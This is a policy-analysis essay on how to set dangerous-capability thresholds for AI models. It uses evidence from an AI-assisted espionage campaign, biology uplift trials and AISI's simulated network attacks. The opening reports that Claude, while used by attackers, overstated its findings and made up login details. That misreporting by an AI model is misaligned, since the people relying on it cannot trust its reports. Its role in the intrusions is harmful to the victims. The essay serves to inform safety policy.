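Claude was unreliable. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its claims carefully, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to attacks without any human involvement.

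Anthropic confirmed that the group still made "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means about five, the group got into roughly one target in six. This rate isn't a value of p for Claude, because each target could involve many attempts and people helped throughout. But it suggests that errors were tolerable when people could check the work quickly. In one of Anthropic's examples, a person took two to ten minutes to review and approve one to four hours of the model's work.

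Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* disputed how much of this was new. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity, doubted the 90% figure and thought existing software and scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies. Seun Ajao, who lectures on data science and AI, found many details plausible but thought Anthropic had probably overstated the case. He added that there would be cause for concern even if it had, because AI tools that anyone can get make spying easier. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial but found it frightening that the AI had largely directed them itself.

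Others complained that they couldn't check the story. The Stack quotes one critic who said Anthropic's report left basic questions unanswered, including what kind of tools the attackers used and what kind of information they took. The 80% to 90% figure is also uncertain because Anthropic could see only what happened on Claude, so its logs would not include any work the group did elsewhere.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that this way of working had since spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. This evidence also comes from Anthropic, which selected its cases because they were notable, so they are little help in estimating how often such attacks succeed. The AWS case is useful partly because Amazon investigated it separately.

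Even on the sceptics' account, a model that made frequent mistakes did useful work in a real espionage campaign. But the sceptics are right that Anthropic's disclosure doesn't show whether the model let the group do something it couldn't otherwise have done.

### Would a search engine reach the threshold?

Critics of a low threshold can point out that search engines, old models and chemistry textbooks are all of some use to criminals. If occasional usefulness is enough, models crossed the threshold years ago. Every new model would cross it too, so it would no longer help developers decide when to strengthen their safeguards. Those safeguards would burden honest users while making little difference.

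Anthropic gave two recent models 250 attempts each at turning a known crash in the Firefox browser into a working attack. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, twice. The test left out some of the browser's defences, and no outsider has repeated it. Still, a rule that triggers on any success would treat the two models alike, although one succeeded about 90 times as often.

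This objection is decisive against a rule that counts any success at all, but weaker against the some-use definition, which requires real use. The number of successes in a test is not enough to determine whether a model is useful. A model that succeeds on 0.8% of attempts could be useful where an attempt costs a few cents and the results can be checked automatically, but it would be worthless where each attempt takes a month.

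### Use beyond existing means

Defenders of the some-use definition can also reply that a model is of real use only if it provides uplift, so a second search engine would be of no real use to someone who already has one. CSIS similarly calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", and says tests should compare the model with the tools an attacker already has.

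This turns a statement about the model into a comparison that involves a person and a date. Someone has to specify at least:

- who the user is, and what skills, money and equipment they already have
- which other tools they could use instead, and whether these include earlier AI models
- what has to improve, and by how much

A model's plan for an experiment is no help to someone without a laboratory, and may be of little help to an expert who could have written it. It could be most dangerous for someone in between to have, who has the equipment but lacks one piece of knowledge. Trials that compare people with and without a model can measure how much it helps this middle group, provided the testers recruit people from it.

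The kind of improvement being measured also matters. Suppose an attacker's existing tools succeed on 2% of attempts, and he replaces them with the 3.4% model. His chance of success rises by about 1.4 percentage points for a single attempt, and by 18 points, from 70% to 88%, over 60 attempts. Over 500 attempts it hardly rises, because he would almost certainly have succeeded anyway. The model still saves him work, because he needs 29 attempts on average to succeed instead of 50. A test that measured only eventual success would miss this. Anthropic's September 2026 definition of uplift suits such cases better because it includes the speed, scale and depth of an attack with and without AI.

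In the GTG-1002 dispute, Mitrokotsa's remark about existing scripts concerns the second item on the list, the tools that the group could have used instead. Anthropic's best evidence against it is speed. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying that human hackers could not have matched the AI's request rate, often several per second. But ordinary software can also send several requests per second. Settling the matter would require comparing the campaign with what the same group could have done using its best conventional tools, and no such comparison seems to exist.

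Comparing each model with last year's would allow the gradual build-up that Jackson and colleagues warned about. A developer could avoid this by comparing every model with the tools available in a fixed year, or with tools that don't use AI. Old models might then qualify after all, but only if they helped someone do more than was possible before.

How large an improvement must be to trigger the threshold remains an open question. Most people would accept a model that halved the cost of defacing websites but might reject one that raised someone's chance of starting an epidemic by one percentage point.

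## The case for setting the bar by expected harm

An epidemic does far more damage than a defaced website, so supporters of a harm-based definition see no reason to use the same success rate as the threshold for both. They would decide how much damage is tolerable and set each threshold at the success rate where the expected damage reaches that limit.

### From a tolerated harm to a success rate

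The expected harm H from one kind of attack in a year is

H = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. If T is the most harm per year that people will tolerate, the attack reaches that limit when

P = T / (N × h)

In an invented example, ten groups a year each try once to start an epidemic with a model's help, and the public will tolerate one success in a hundred years. If we count harm in epidemics, h is 1 and T is 0.01 a year, so the bar is 0.01 / 10, or 0.1%. That allows one success in the 1,000 attempts made over a century.

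The same formula gives very different bars for other attacks (again with invented figures):

| Attack | Attempts a year | Harm per success | Tolerated harm a year | Bar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting an epidemic | 10 | 1 epidemic | 0.01 epidemics | 0.1% |
| Breaking into a company | 5,000 | $200,000 | $100 million | 10% |
| Defacing a website | 100,000 | $500 | $100 million | None |

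Website defacement has no bar because even a model that always succeeded would do only $50 million of damage. A model that succeeded on 3.4% of attempts would be at 34 times the bar for epidemics but well under the bar for company break-ins. Each retry after a failure counts towards N.

Some attacks would succeed without the model, so the limit should apply to the harm that the model adds. Suppose the ten groups would each have had a 0.02% chance of success without the model, or 0.002 epidemics a year in total. If the public tolerates one additional epidemic per century, the total may rise to 0.012 a year and the bar becomes 0.12%. But a good model might also lead ten more groups to try. There would then be 20 attempts a year, and the bar would fall to 0.06%.

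### How much harm is tolerable?

Koessler and colleagues recommend using limits on risk to help choose capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first set the limit, then trace how a capability could lead to harm, and finally find the level of capability at which the risk would pass the limit. Developers would still test for the capability. In 2024, they thought that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglected how likely that harm was, which can make thresholds too strict.

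They also argue that a common unit, such as expected deaths, would help a company spend its safety budget consistently. Without one, it might accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without realising it.

Other industries already have numerical limits on risk. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

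These precedents don't settle what the limit for AI should be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. If there were ten attempts a year at an attack of that size, the limit on each attempt's chance of success would be between one in 10 million and one in a trillion.

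A yearly one-in-a-million chance of ten million deaths has the same expected harm as ten deaths every year. Many people would find the first much worse, and regulators often set separate limits for events that kill many people at once.

Recent laws give a starting point for the size of the harm. Anterola and colleagues report that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In SB 53, these figures apply to a single incident. To derive a success rate from these figures, someone must still decide how often such an incident can be tolerated and estimate how often people will try to cause one.

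### Turning test results into probabilities

P is the chance that a real attack succeeds, which no test of a model measures directly. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate it by asking experts. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the risk, each with a type of attacker, a target and a kind of attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage.
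3. Estimate these quantities for a world without AI, using past incidents where possible.
4. Choose tests of AI models that are relevant to each quantity.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that performed at a given level on the test.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation that repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges.

In the fifth step, an expert might estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malicious software if a particular coding task were the hardest its model could solve. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers, and then revise them. The aim is to support claims of the form "if a model scores above this level, we are 90% confident that the expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year".

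Murray and colleagues tell the experts that "could solve" in the question means the model solves the task, as well as easier ones, more than nine times in ten and mostly fails on harder ones. The harm-based method therefore still relies on a definition of reliable mastery. Experts following these instructions would have no obvious way to place a model that solved a hard task three times in ten, although such a model could be quite useful to a patient attacker. The method could probably accommodate such a model if the question included a success rate for each task.

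The work is also slow. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time effort from people who understand both AI and the relevant field. An earlier exercise, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), related scores on hacking puzzles to the probabilities in a risk model, and offered the results only as indicative estimates.

### An estimate for cyberattacks

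Anterola and colleagues apply this approach to Claude Mythos Preview. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this sum among ten pathways, from phishing (tricking people into giving away their passwords) to attacks on critical infrastructure.

One pathway to harm is ransomware attacks on large companies. The estimate starts from a baseline of 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed and do $4 million of damage each, or $100 billion in total. It assumes that the model adds 10% more attempts and that 60% of these succeed, because the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten runs. The added damage is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

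Over all ten pathways, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model online. They then multiply this by a factor for how the developer releases the model:

| Who has access | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone can download the model | 2 | $136 billion |
| Anyone can use it online | 1 | $68 billion |
| Anyone can use it online, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $39 billion |
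| Only vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.3 billion |
| Only the developer's staff | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare these figures with a limit of $1 billion a year. They take the amount from SB 53, although the law applies it to a single incident and most of their total comes from small crimes. Unrestricted online access exceeds the limit even if the $500 billion baseline is five times too high. Access for vetted customers stays below it, but this result depends on multipliers that aren't based on measurements.

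Anterola and colleagues call the result provisional and describe their parameters as their own "priors", or assumptions they would revise as evidence came in. They count only the added attempts, but if existing ransomware gangs also adopted the model and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, the added harm on that pathway would be $32 billion rather than $12 billion. When they instead estimate the attack's success rate by multiplying the chances of success at each stage, they get 8.4% rather than 60%, which would reduce the $12 billion to less than $2 billion. They also assume that defenders gain nothing from AI.

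The harm figures from Anterola and colleagues also give a bar, but only for some pathways. The two pathways that involve attacks on large companies add 7,500 attempts in total, and each success causes $4 million in harm. Alone, these pathways would reach the $1 billion limit at a success rate of about 3.3%. But the other pathways, mostly phishing and similar crimes, add nearly $50 billion even if the model never completes the simulated attack, so no success rate on that test is low enough to keep the total under the limit. This may be why the trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose for cyberattacks does not depend on their harm figures.

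### Too little evidence for a number in biology

Anterola and colleagues set up the same calculation for biological weapons but don't fill in the numbers. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing a pathogen to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. AI models have so far helped mainly with the stages that require information. If a model raised the chance of success in planning from 50% to 100% and did nothing else, the chance of a complete attack would only double, and it would stay tiny if the laboratory stages remained very hard. Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design are starting to make the laboratory stages easier.

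Estimates for cyberattacks can be wrong, but researchers can correct them using breach reports and simulated networks. There are almost no sophisticated modern biological attacks to learn from. Experts would have to estimate how well a hypothetical group would do at something nobody has recently done, and no outcome could confirm their estimate.

Anterola and colleagues also found no biological test that covers the whole attack, has been independently validated, and is still hard enough to distinguish between the best models. For now they describe only what a trigger should look like. A simulation with wide ranges for the uncertain inputs would have to show that a model multiplies the chance of a complete attack by some preset factor, with the gains coming mainly from the physically difficult stages.

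### A person with a model

In misuse calculations, P depends on the person as well as the model. An expert may notice a missing step in the model's instructions that would cause a novice to fail. Uplift is therefore a property of the user and model together, such as "a biology undergraduate with this model".

A novice using a model can do worse than the model alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on biology problems solvable at a computer. Those with models were about four times as accurate. But the models often did better still without the novices, so a developer that tested only the model would have overestimated what these users could do with it.

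Laboratory work widens the gap between what a model can do and what a person using it can do, because someone has to carry out the instructions by hand. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether such a model would help a novice in a laboratory.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and could try each task as often as they liked.

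The main outcome was completing three tasks that represent the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that researchers use to carry genes. Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three.

The models seem to have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without them. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. In DNA assembly, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

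Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect on the main outcome. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks after the trial and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

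### What each definition makes of the trial

Under a reliable-mastery definition, the models lacked the capability. About 95% of the people who used them failed to complete the sequence, and almost a third failed even at the task where the models seemed to help most.

The some-use definition is harder to apply. Four novices completed the sequence with a model's help, but five completed it without one, so the trial does not show that the models enabled anyone to do it who otherwise couldn't. Someone who counted faster or more frequent success at growing cells as real use could say the models had reached the threshold. A cautious developer could also treat the threshold as reached, because the interval includes a doubling of success and the trial therefore cannot rule out substantial uplift.

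Under the harm-based definition, it would be a mistake to compare the 5.2% directly with the 0.1% bar from the invented example. The novices had a stocked laboratory, and the researchers had divided the work into separate tasks and left out steps such as acquiring materials. The internet group would also have passed that bar. A more sensible calculation starts with the chance of a real attack succeeding without AI and multiplies it by the estimated effect of the model. Assuming that the effect on a typical task also applies to a whole attack, and that there are 1,000 attempts in a century, the model would add this many successful attacks:

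| Chance of success without AI (invented) | Added per century if the model's effect is 1.42 times | Added per century if it is 2.62 times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.1% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 4.2 | 16 |

If the public tolerates one additional attack per century, the model stays under the threshold in the top row and exceeds it in the bottom row. In the middle row, the central estimate is under the threshold and the upper estimate is over it. A larger trial would help only in the middle row. In the other rows, the verdict depends on the chance of success without AI, which the trial was not designed to measure.

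The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Anthropic's own trials offer some evidence on slightly later models. According to Anterola and colleagues, people's scores for written laboratory protocols were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results lacked confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise, and a better written protocol doesn't guarantee success in the laboratory.

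### Are the inputs just guesses?

Critics can fairly say that a calculation with three unknown inputs gives false precision. Koessler and colleagues consider the lack of reliable estimates the main limitation of this approach.

The wet-lab trial gives the critics some support. Before the results were out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with excellent forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report that the forecast success rates were 12% with the internet and 27% with models. The forecasters were too optimistic about both groups and expected a gap of 15 percentage points that did not appear. A harm-based threshold for biology would rely on estimates from the same kinds of people.

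Experts may do better where they have more data. Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert for review, and he objected to all three. The test was small and had only one reviewer.

Defenders of the harm-based definition can reply that every threshold contains such guesses, whether or not anyone writes them down. Suppose a developer sets the bar for starting an epidemic at an 80% success rate because it wants proof of mastery. With ten attempts a year, a model just under that bar would lead to nearly eight epidemics a year. The developer must believe that attempts are much rarer than this, or that something else would stop them. To use the formula, it has to state which of these it believes, and others can then challenge the claim.

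This is a good argument for doing the calculation, but not for letting its result determine the threshold. A company that wants to avoid a threshold can also lower its estimates, and because the formula multiplies three inputs, halving each one reduces the expected harm to an eighth. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving different parts of the calculation to separate assessors and having regulators check the work. They conclude that risk estimates should inform capability thresholds without determining them, at least until the estimates improve.

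### When the threshold depends on the release

The other main criticism is that expected harm depends on who can use the model, not only on the model itself. By Anterola and colleagues' figures, a model that is far over the limit when anyone can use it falls under the limit when only vetted customers can. An announcement that a model "has not reached the threshold" could then mean either that the model is weak or that it is dangerous but the company restricts who can use it.

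A developer can avoid this by setting the bar as if the public had full access to the model without safeguards. The calculation then gives a required success rate for a stated user with the model, which the developer can test for without considering its release plans. The developer can use the multiplier afterwards to work out how strong the safeguards have to be. For Mythos Preview, Anterola and colleagues calculate that safeguards would have to reduce the harm to about 1.5% of its level under public access to meet the $1 billion limit. A company that restricts access would have to show that its customer checks and monitoring achieve that reduction. It would also have to protect the model's weights, because a thief who published them would immediately raise the multiplier from about 0 to 2.

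The bar can still change after the release conditions are fixed. If a vaccine prevented 90% of the deaths from an epidemic, for example, the bar would rise from 0.1% to 1%, assuming the tolerated number of deaths stayed the same. A bar that never changed would eventually be wrong, but a company that can revise it at any time could do so just as its next model was about to reach it. If the company published the old and new inputs side by side, outsiders could at least see whether the danger had changed or only the company's estimate of it.

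## How each definition changes when a threshold triggers

A company that requires reliable mastery will apply its safeguards later than one that acts on some real-world use. How much later depends on how fast models improve and how many times testers run them. Two sets of test results are detailed enough to work out the delay. One comes from simulated cyberattacks, in which each run either succeeds or fails, and the other from METR's time horizons, which METR reports for success rates of both 50% and 80%.

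### Ten attempts at a 32-step attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. A run counts as a full-chain completion if the model finishes every step.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to manage this, in 3 of its 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, with an average of 16 steps and no completions. AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

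AISI reports 3 completions in 10 runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while Anterola and colleagues give 2 in 10, citing the report OpenAI published with the model. The figures may come from different sets of runs.

The simulated network is an easier target than most real ones. The model starts with access to it, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access.

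### What ten runs can show

A model's true success rate is the share of runs it would complete if testers ran it a very large number of times. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of this rate. An exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval measures the uncertainty in that estimate.

If a model completes a task in 3 of 10 runs, the 95% interval for its true success rate is 6.7% to 65%. The lower end is the rate at which three or more completions would have only a 2.5% chance of happening, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would have that chance. If testers calculated such intervals for many models, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate, provided that each model's runs are independent and equally likely to succeed. The interval is called "exact" because it is calculated directly from the probability of each possible count. The common shortcut, a bell curve,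 is inaccurate for so few runs.

The calculation is simpler when a model never succeeds. If its true rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. This equals 2.5% when

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 31%

A model that fails ten times out of ten could therefore have a true success rate of almost one in three.

Anterola and colleagues nevertheless list the success rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex as below 5%, based on ten failed runs each. They give the same figure for Claude Opus 4.5 after 15 failed runs, but 15 failures are compatible with a true rate of up to 22%. Showing that a rate is below 5% from failed runs alone would take about 72 failures in a row. AISI also gave Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex the full computing budget in only five of their runs each, and five failures are compatible with a true rate of up to 52%.

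The true rates may well have been below 5%, because Opus 4.6 completed only half the steps on average and so usually ended far from the finish. This is a judgement based on how the runs went, and others could reasonably disagree.

### Three rules for the same runs

Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards once its model "can complete the attack on The Last Ones". It could apply the promise in at least three ways:

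- Any success: the model has completed the attack at least once.
- At least half: the model completed the attack in at least half of its runs.
- Proven 80%: the whole 95% interval is at or above 80%.

The any-success rule is a little looser than a some-use definition, which also asks whether the success would be useful to someone. The proven-80% rule is a form of reliable mastery. With the published results, the rules give these answers:

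| Model | Completions | 95% interval | Any success | At least half | Proven 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | No | No | No |
| GPT-5.5 (count by Anterola and colleagues) | 2 of 10 | 2.5% to 56% | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-5.5 (count by AISI) | 3 of 10 | 6.7% to 65% | Yes | No | No |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 6.7% to 65% | Yes | No | No |
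| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | Yes | Yes | No |

The any-success rule triggers for both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The at-least-half rule triggers only for the newer version of Mythos Preview, and the proven-80% rule doesn't trigger for either model.

The at-least-half rule separates two versions of the same model, but the difference could be luck. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, they would still differ by three or more completions in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which the earlier one never finished, so AISI has another reason to think the newer version is stronger.

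No model could have met the proven-80% rule in ten runs, because even ten successes out of ten give an interval that starts at 69%. The shortest record that meets the rule is 17 out of 17. A model with a true rate of 80% has a 2.3% chance of succeeding 17 times in a row, compared with 2.8% for 16 times. If the model fails once, it needs 25 successes in 26 runs.

The rule also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the safeguards. Companies sometimes reverse that burden by promising to act when they can't rule a capability out. If the company had to act unless the data ruled out a true success rate of 80%, the newer Mythos Preview would trigger the safeguards, because its interval reaches 88%, but GPT-5.5 would not. If the bar were 50% instead, even Opus 4.5 would trigger them, since five failures at the full budget don't rule out a success rate of 52%.

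If a company has to act only when a capability is proven, it can avoid acting by running few tests. Requiring the company to rule the capability out gives it a better incentive, because it then needs to run many.

The harm-based definition first needs a threshold success rate. The harm figures from Anterola and colleagues put it at about 3.3%, the rate at which attacks on large companies alone would reach the $1 billion limit. Three completions in ten runs are enough to show that a model is above this threshold, but two are not, so the verdict on GPT-5.5 depends on which count of its completions is correct. Showing that a model is below the threshold would take about 110 failed runs in a row. These comparisons treat the simulated network as a real company, so they probably exaggerate the danger.

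### Acting on the first completion

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should trigger enhanced safeguards when its rate of completing the full attack chain on The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero. Testers would use a fixed computing budget and announce the number of runs in advance. This is the lowest of several planned triggers, with higher ones for models that find unknown flaws in software or break into well-protected networks.

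They give two reasons for starting at zero. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack, so they regard the first completion as a real change in what models can do. They also think a yes-or-no boundary is easier to defend than a figure such as 5%.

Requiring the lower end of the exact binomial interval to be above zero triggers the threshold after a single success, just as the any-success rule does. The requirement is meant to prevent one lucky run from deciding the matter, but a model that has completed the attack once can't have a true success rate of zero, so the interval always excludes zero. It starts at 0.25% after one success in ten runs, and still slightly above zero after one success in a thousand.

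The rule also depends on a numerical choice, the number of runs. With ten runs, a model whose true success rate is 6.7% has an even chance of triggering the safeguards. With 100 runs, a model whose true success rate is 0.7% has the same chance. Whoever chooses the number of runs is in effect setting the threshold, and would have to defend that choice just as they would have to defend a threshold of 5%.

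The rule could do what Anterola and colleagues intended if the interval had to start above some positive figure, such as 5%. Three completions in ten would then be enough, but two would not. However, someone would have to justify the 5%, so the rule would lose the advantage of a yes-or-no boundary. They could also keep the any-success rule and accept that one run can decide the result. That would be reasonable here, since a model is very unlikely to get through 32 steps by accident.

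### A harder network, solved every time

AISI has since built harder networks. In December 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described one with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

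Neither Astra model meets the proven-80% rule, because the intervals start at 74% for 12 out of 12 and at 72% for 11 out of 11. GPT-6.2 Astra would have needed five more successes. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the model's median run cost $168, so $840 of computing could have changed the verdict. Safeguards for a model like this shouldn't depend on such a small expense. A company that adopts such a rule should work out how many runs it requires before testing starts.

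In practice, people didn't wait for 17 successes. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that researchers took the results as evidence that both models had reached the highest cyber threshold in OpenAI's policy.

Apart from the number of runs, the choice of rule hardly matters on this network. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and the Astra models always did, so a threshold of 10%, 50% or 80% would be crossed between the same two generations. On The Last Ones, success rates rose more gradually and each rule produced a different result. The definitions of capability lead to different trigger dates only when some models succeed on some runs and fail on others.

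More runs would not make the conditions more realistic. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to the attack. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected systems more easily than AISI had intended.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

To calculate a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses those times as the task lengths. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon for a given success rate is the task length at which the curve passes through that rate. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, this is not how long the model itself runs.

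On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, both from the same runs. A company could truthfully say that the model can do tasks of nearly five hours or that it can do tasks of under half an hour, depending on the success rate it used.

METR has found that horizons grow roughly exponentially, so it helps to measure the gap in doublings. The 50% horizon is currently 289 minutes and the 80% horizon is 27 minutes, a ratio of 10.7. The 80% horizon therefore has to double about 3.4 times to reach the current 50% horizon.

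### From a success rate to a delay

If the 50% and 80% time horizons both double every D days, an 80% rule triggers 3.4 × D days after a 50% rule for tasks of the same length. METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, which gives a delay of about 304 days, or 10 months. With a doubling time of 207 days, close to what METR first reported for the years since 2019, the delay is about 23 months.

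A threshold might trigger when a model "can do a week's work", meaning tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. If horizons grow at the faster pace from Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the 50% horizon would pass 40 hours around August 2026 and the 80% horizon around June 2027.

The fitted curve also gives dates for other success rates, relative to a 50% rule:

| Required success rate | Doublings | At 89 days per doubling | At 207 days per doubling |
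| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | −5.4 | 16 months earlier | 37 months earlier |
| 20% | −3.4 | 10 months earlier | 23 months earlier |
| 50% | 0 | Same time | Same time |
| 80% | 3.4 | 10 months later | 23 months later |
| 95% | 7.3 | 21 months later | 49 months later |
| 99% | 11.3 | 33 months later | 77 months later |

A company that treats 10% as enough for real use would apply its safeguards about three years before one that requires 95%, even at the faster pace. The rows for 95% and 99% are the least trustworthy because they depend most on the choice of curve.

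Delays of this length matter partly because competitors catch up. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on simulated network attacks as Opus 4.5 had in November 2025. It estimated that such open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. If that gap also held for the tasks in a threshold, an open model would reach the 50% level before the leading company's 80% rule triggered, and nobody could reliably add safeguards to the open model after its release.

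### Will the gap stay the same?

The delay calculation assumes that progress continues at a steady pace and that the gap between the two horizons stays at 3.4 doublings. Some evidence supports a stable gap. In November 2025, AISI estimated that its own time horizons for cyber tasks were doubling every eight months at both 50% and 80% success, which would keep the ratio between the two constant.

METR's figures for individual models are less regular. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a collection of short posts, reports horizons of 92 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80% for OpenAI's o3, and 137 and 25 minutes for GPT-5. The gap between the two horizons was 2.2 doublings for o3, 2.5 for GPT-5 and 3.4 for Opus 4.5.

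Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.5 three months later, the longest 50% horizon more than doubled, from 137 to 289 minutes, while the 80% horizon rose only from 25 to 27 minutes. Three models are too few to show a trend, and each estimate is noisy. If horizons double every 89 days, the delay would be about seven months instead of ten using GPT-5's smaller gap between the 50% and 80% horizons.

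The pace may also change. AISI calculated from METR's data that 80% horizons had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, a gap of 3.4 doublings would mean a delay of about 14 months. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers this estimate very uncertain and gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, the same gap would close in about seven months.

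Other data suggest a longer delay for real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, while work inside companies is messier. He reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon for real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's chart predicts. An 80% rule based on those tasks could trigger long after one based on METR's tasks.

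*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) assesses models on work related to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's latest update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models are still worse at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. On a task like this, models would meet neither a 10% rule nor an 80% one.

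At the other extreme, a model can succeed so often that the two horizons can't be told apart. The longest cyber task in AISI's set takes a person 12 hours. AISI says that Mythos Preview always completed the six tasks of eight hours or more, and that GPT-5.5 always completed five of them, even with a tight limit on computing. Both models come close to reliable mastery of these tasks, but GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, a simulated network, in at most 3 runs out of 10. A company could therefore find that GPT-5.5 had mastered cyberattacks if it used only the shorter, self-contained tasks, but not if it used the simulated network.

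### When the model cheats

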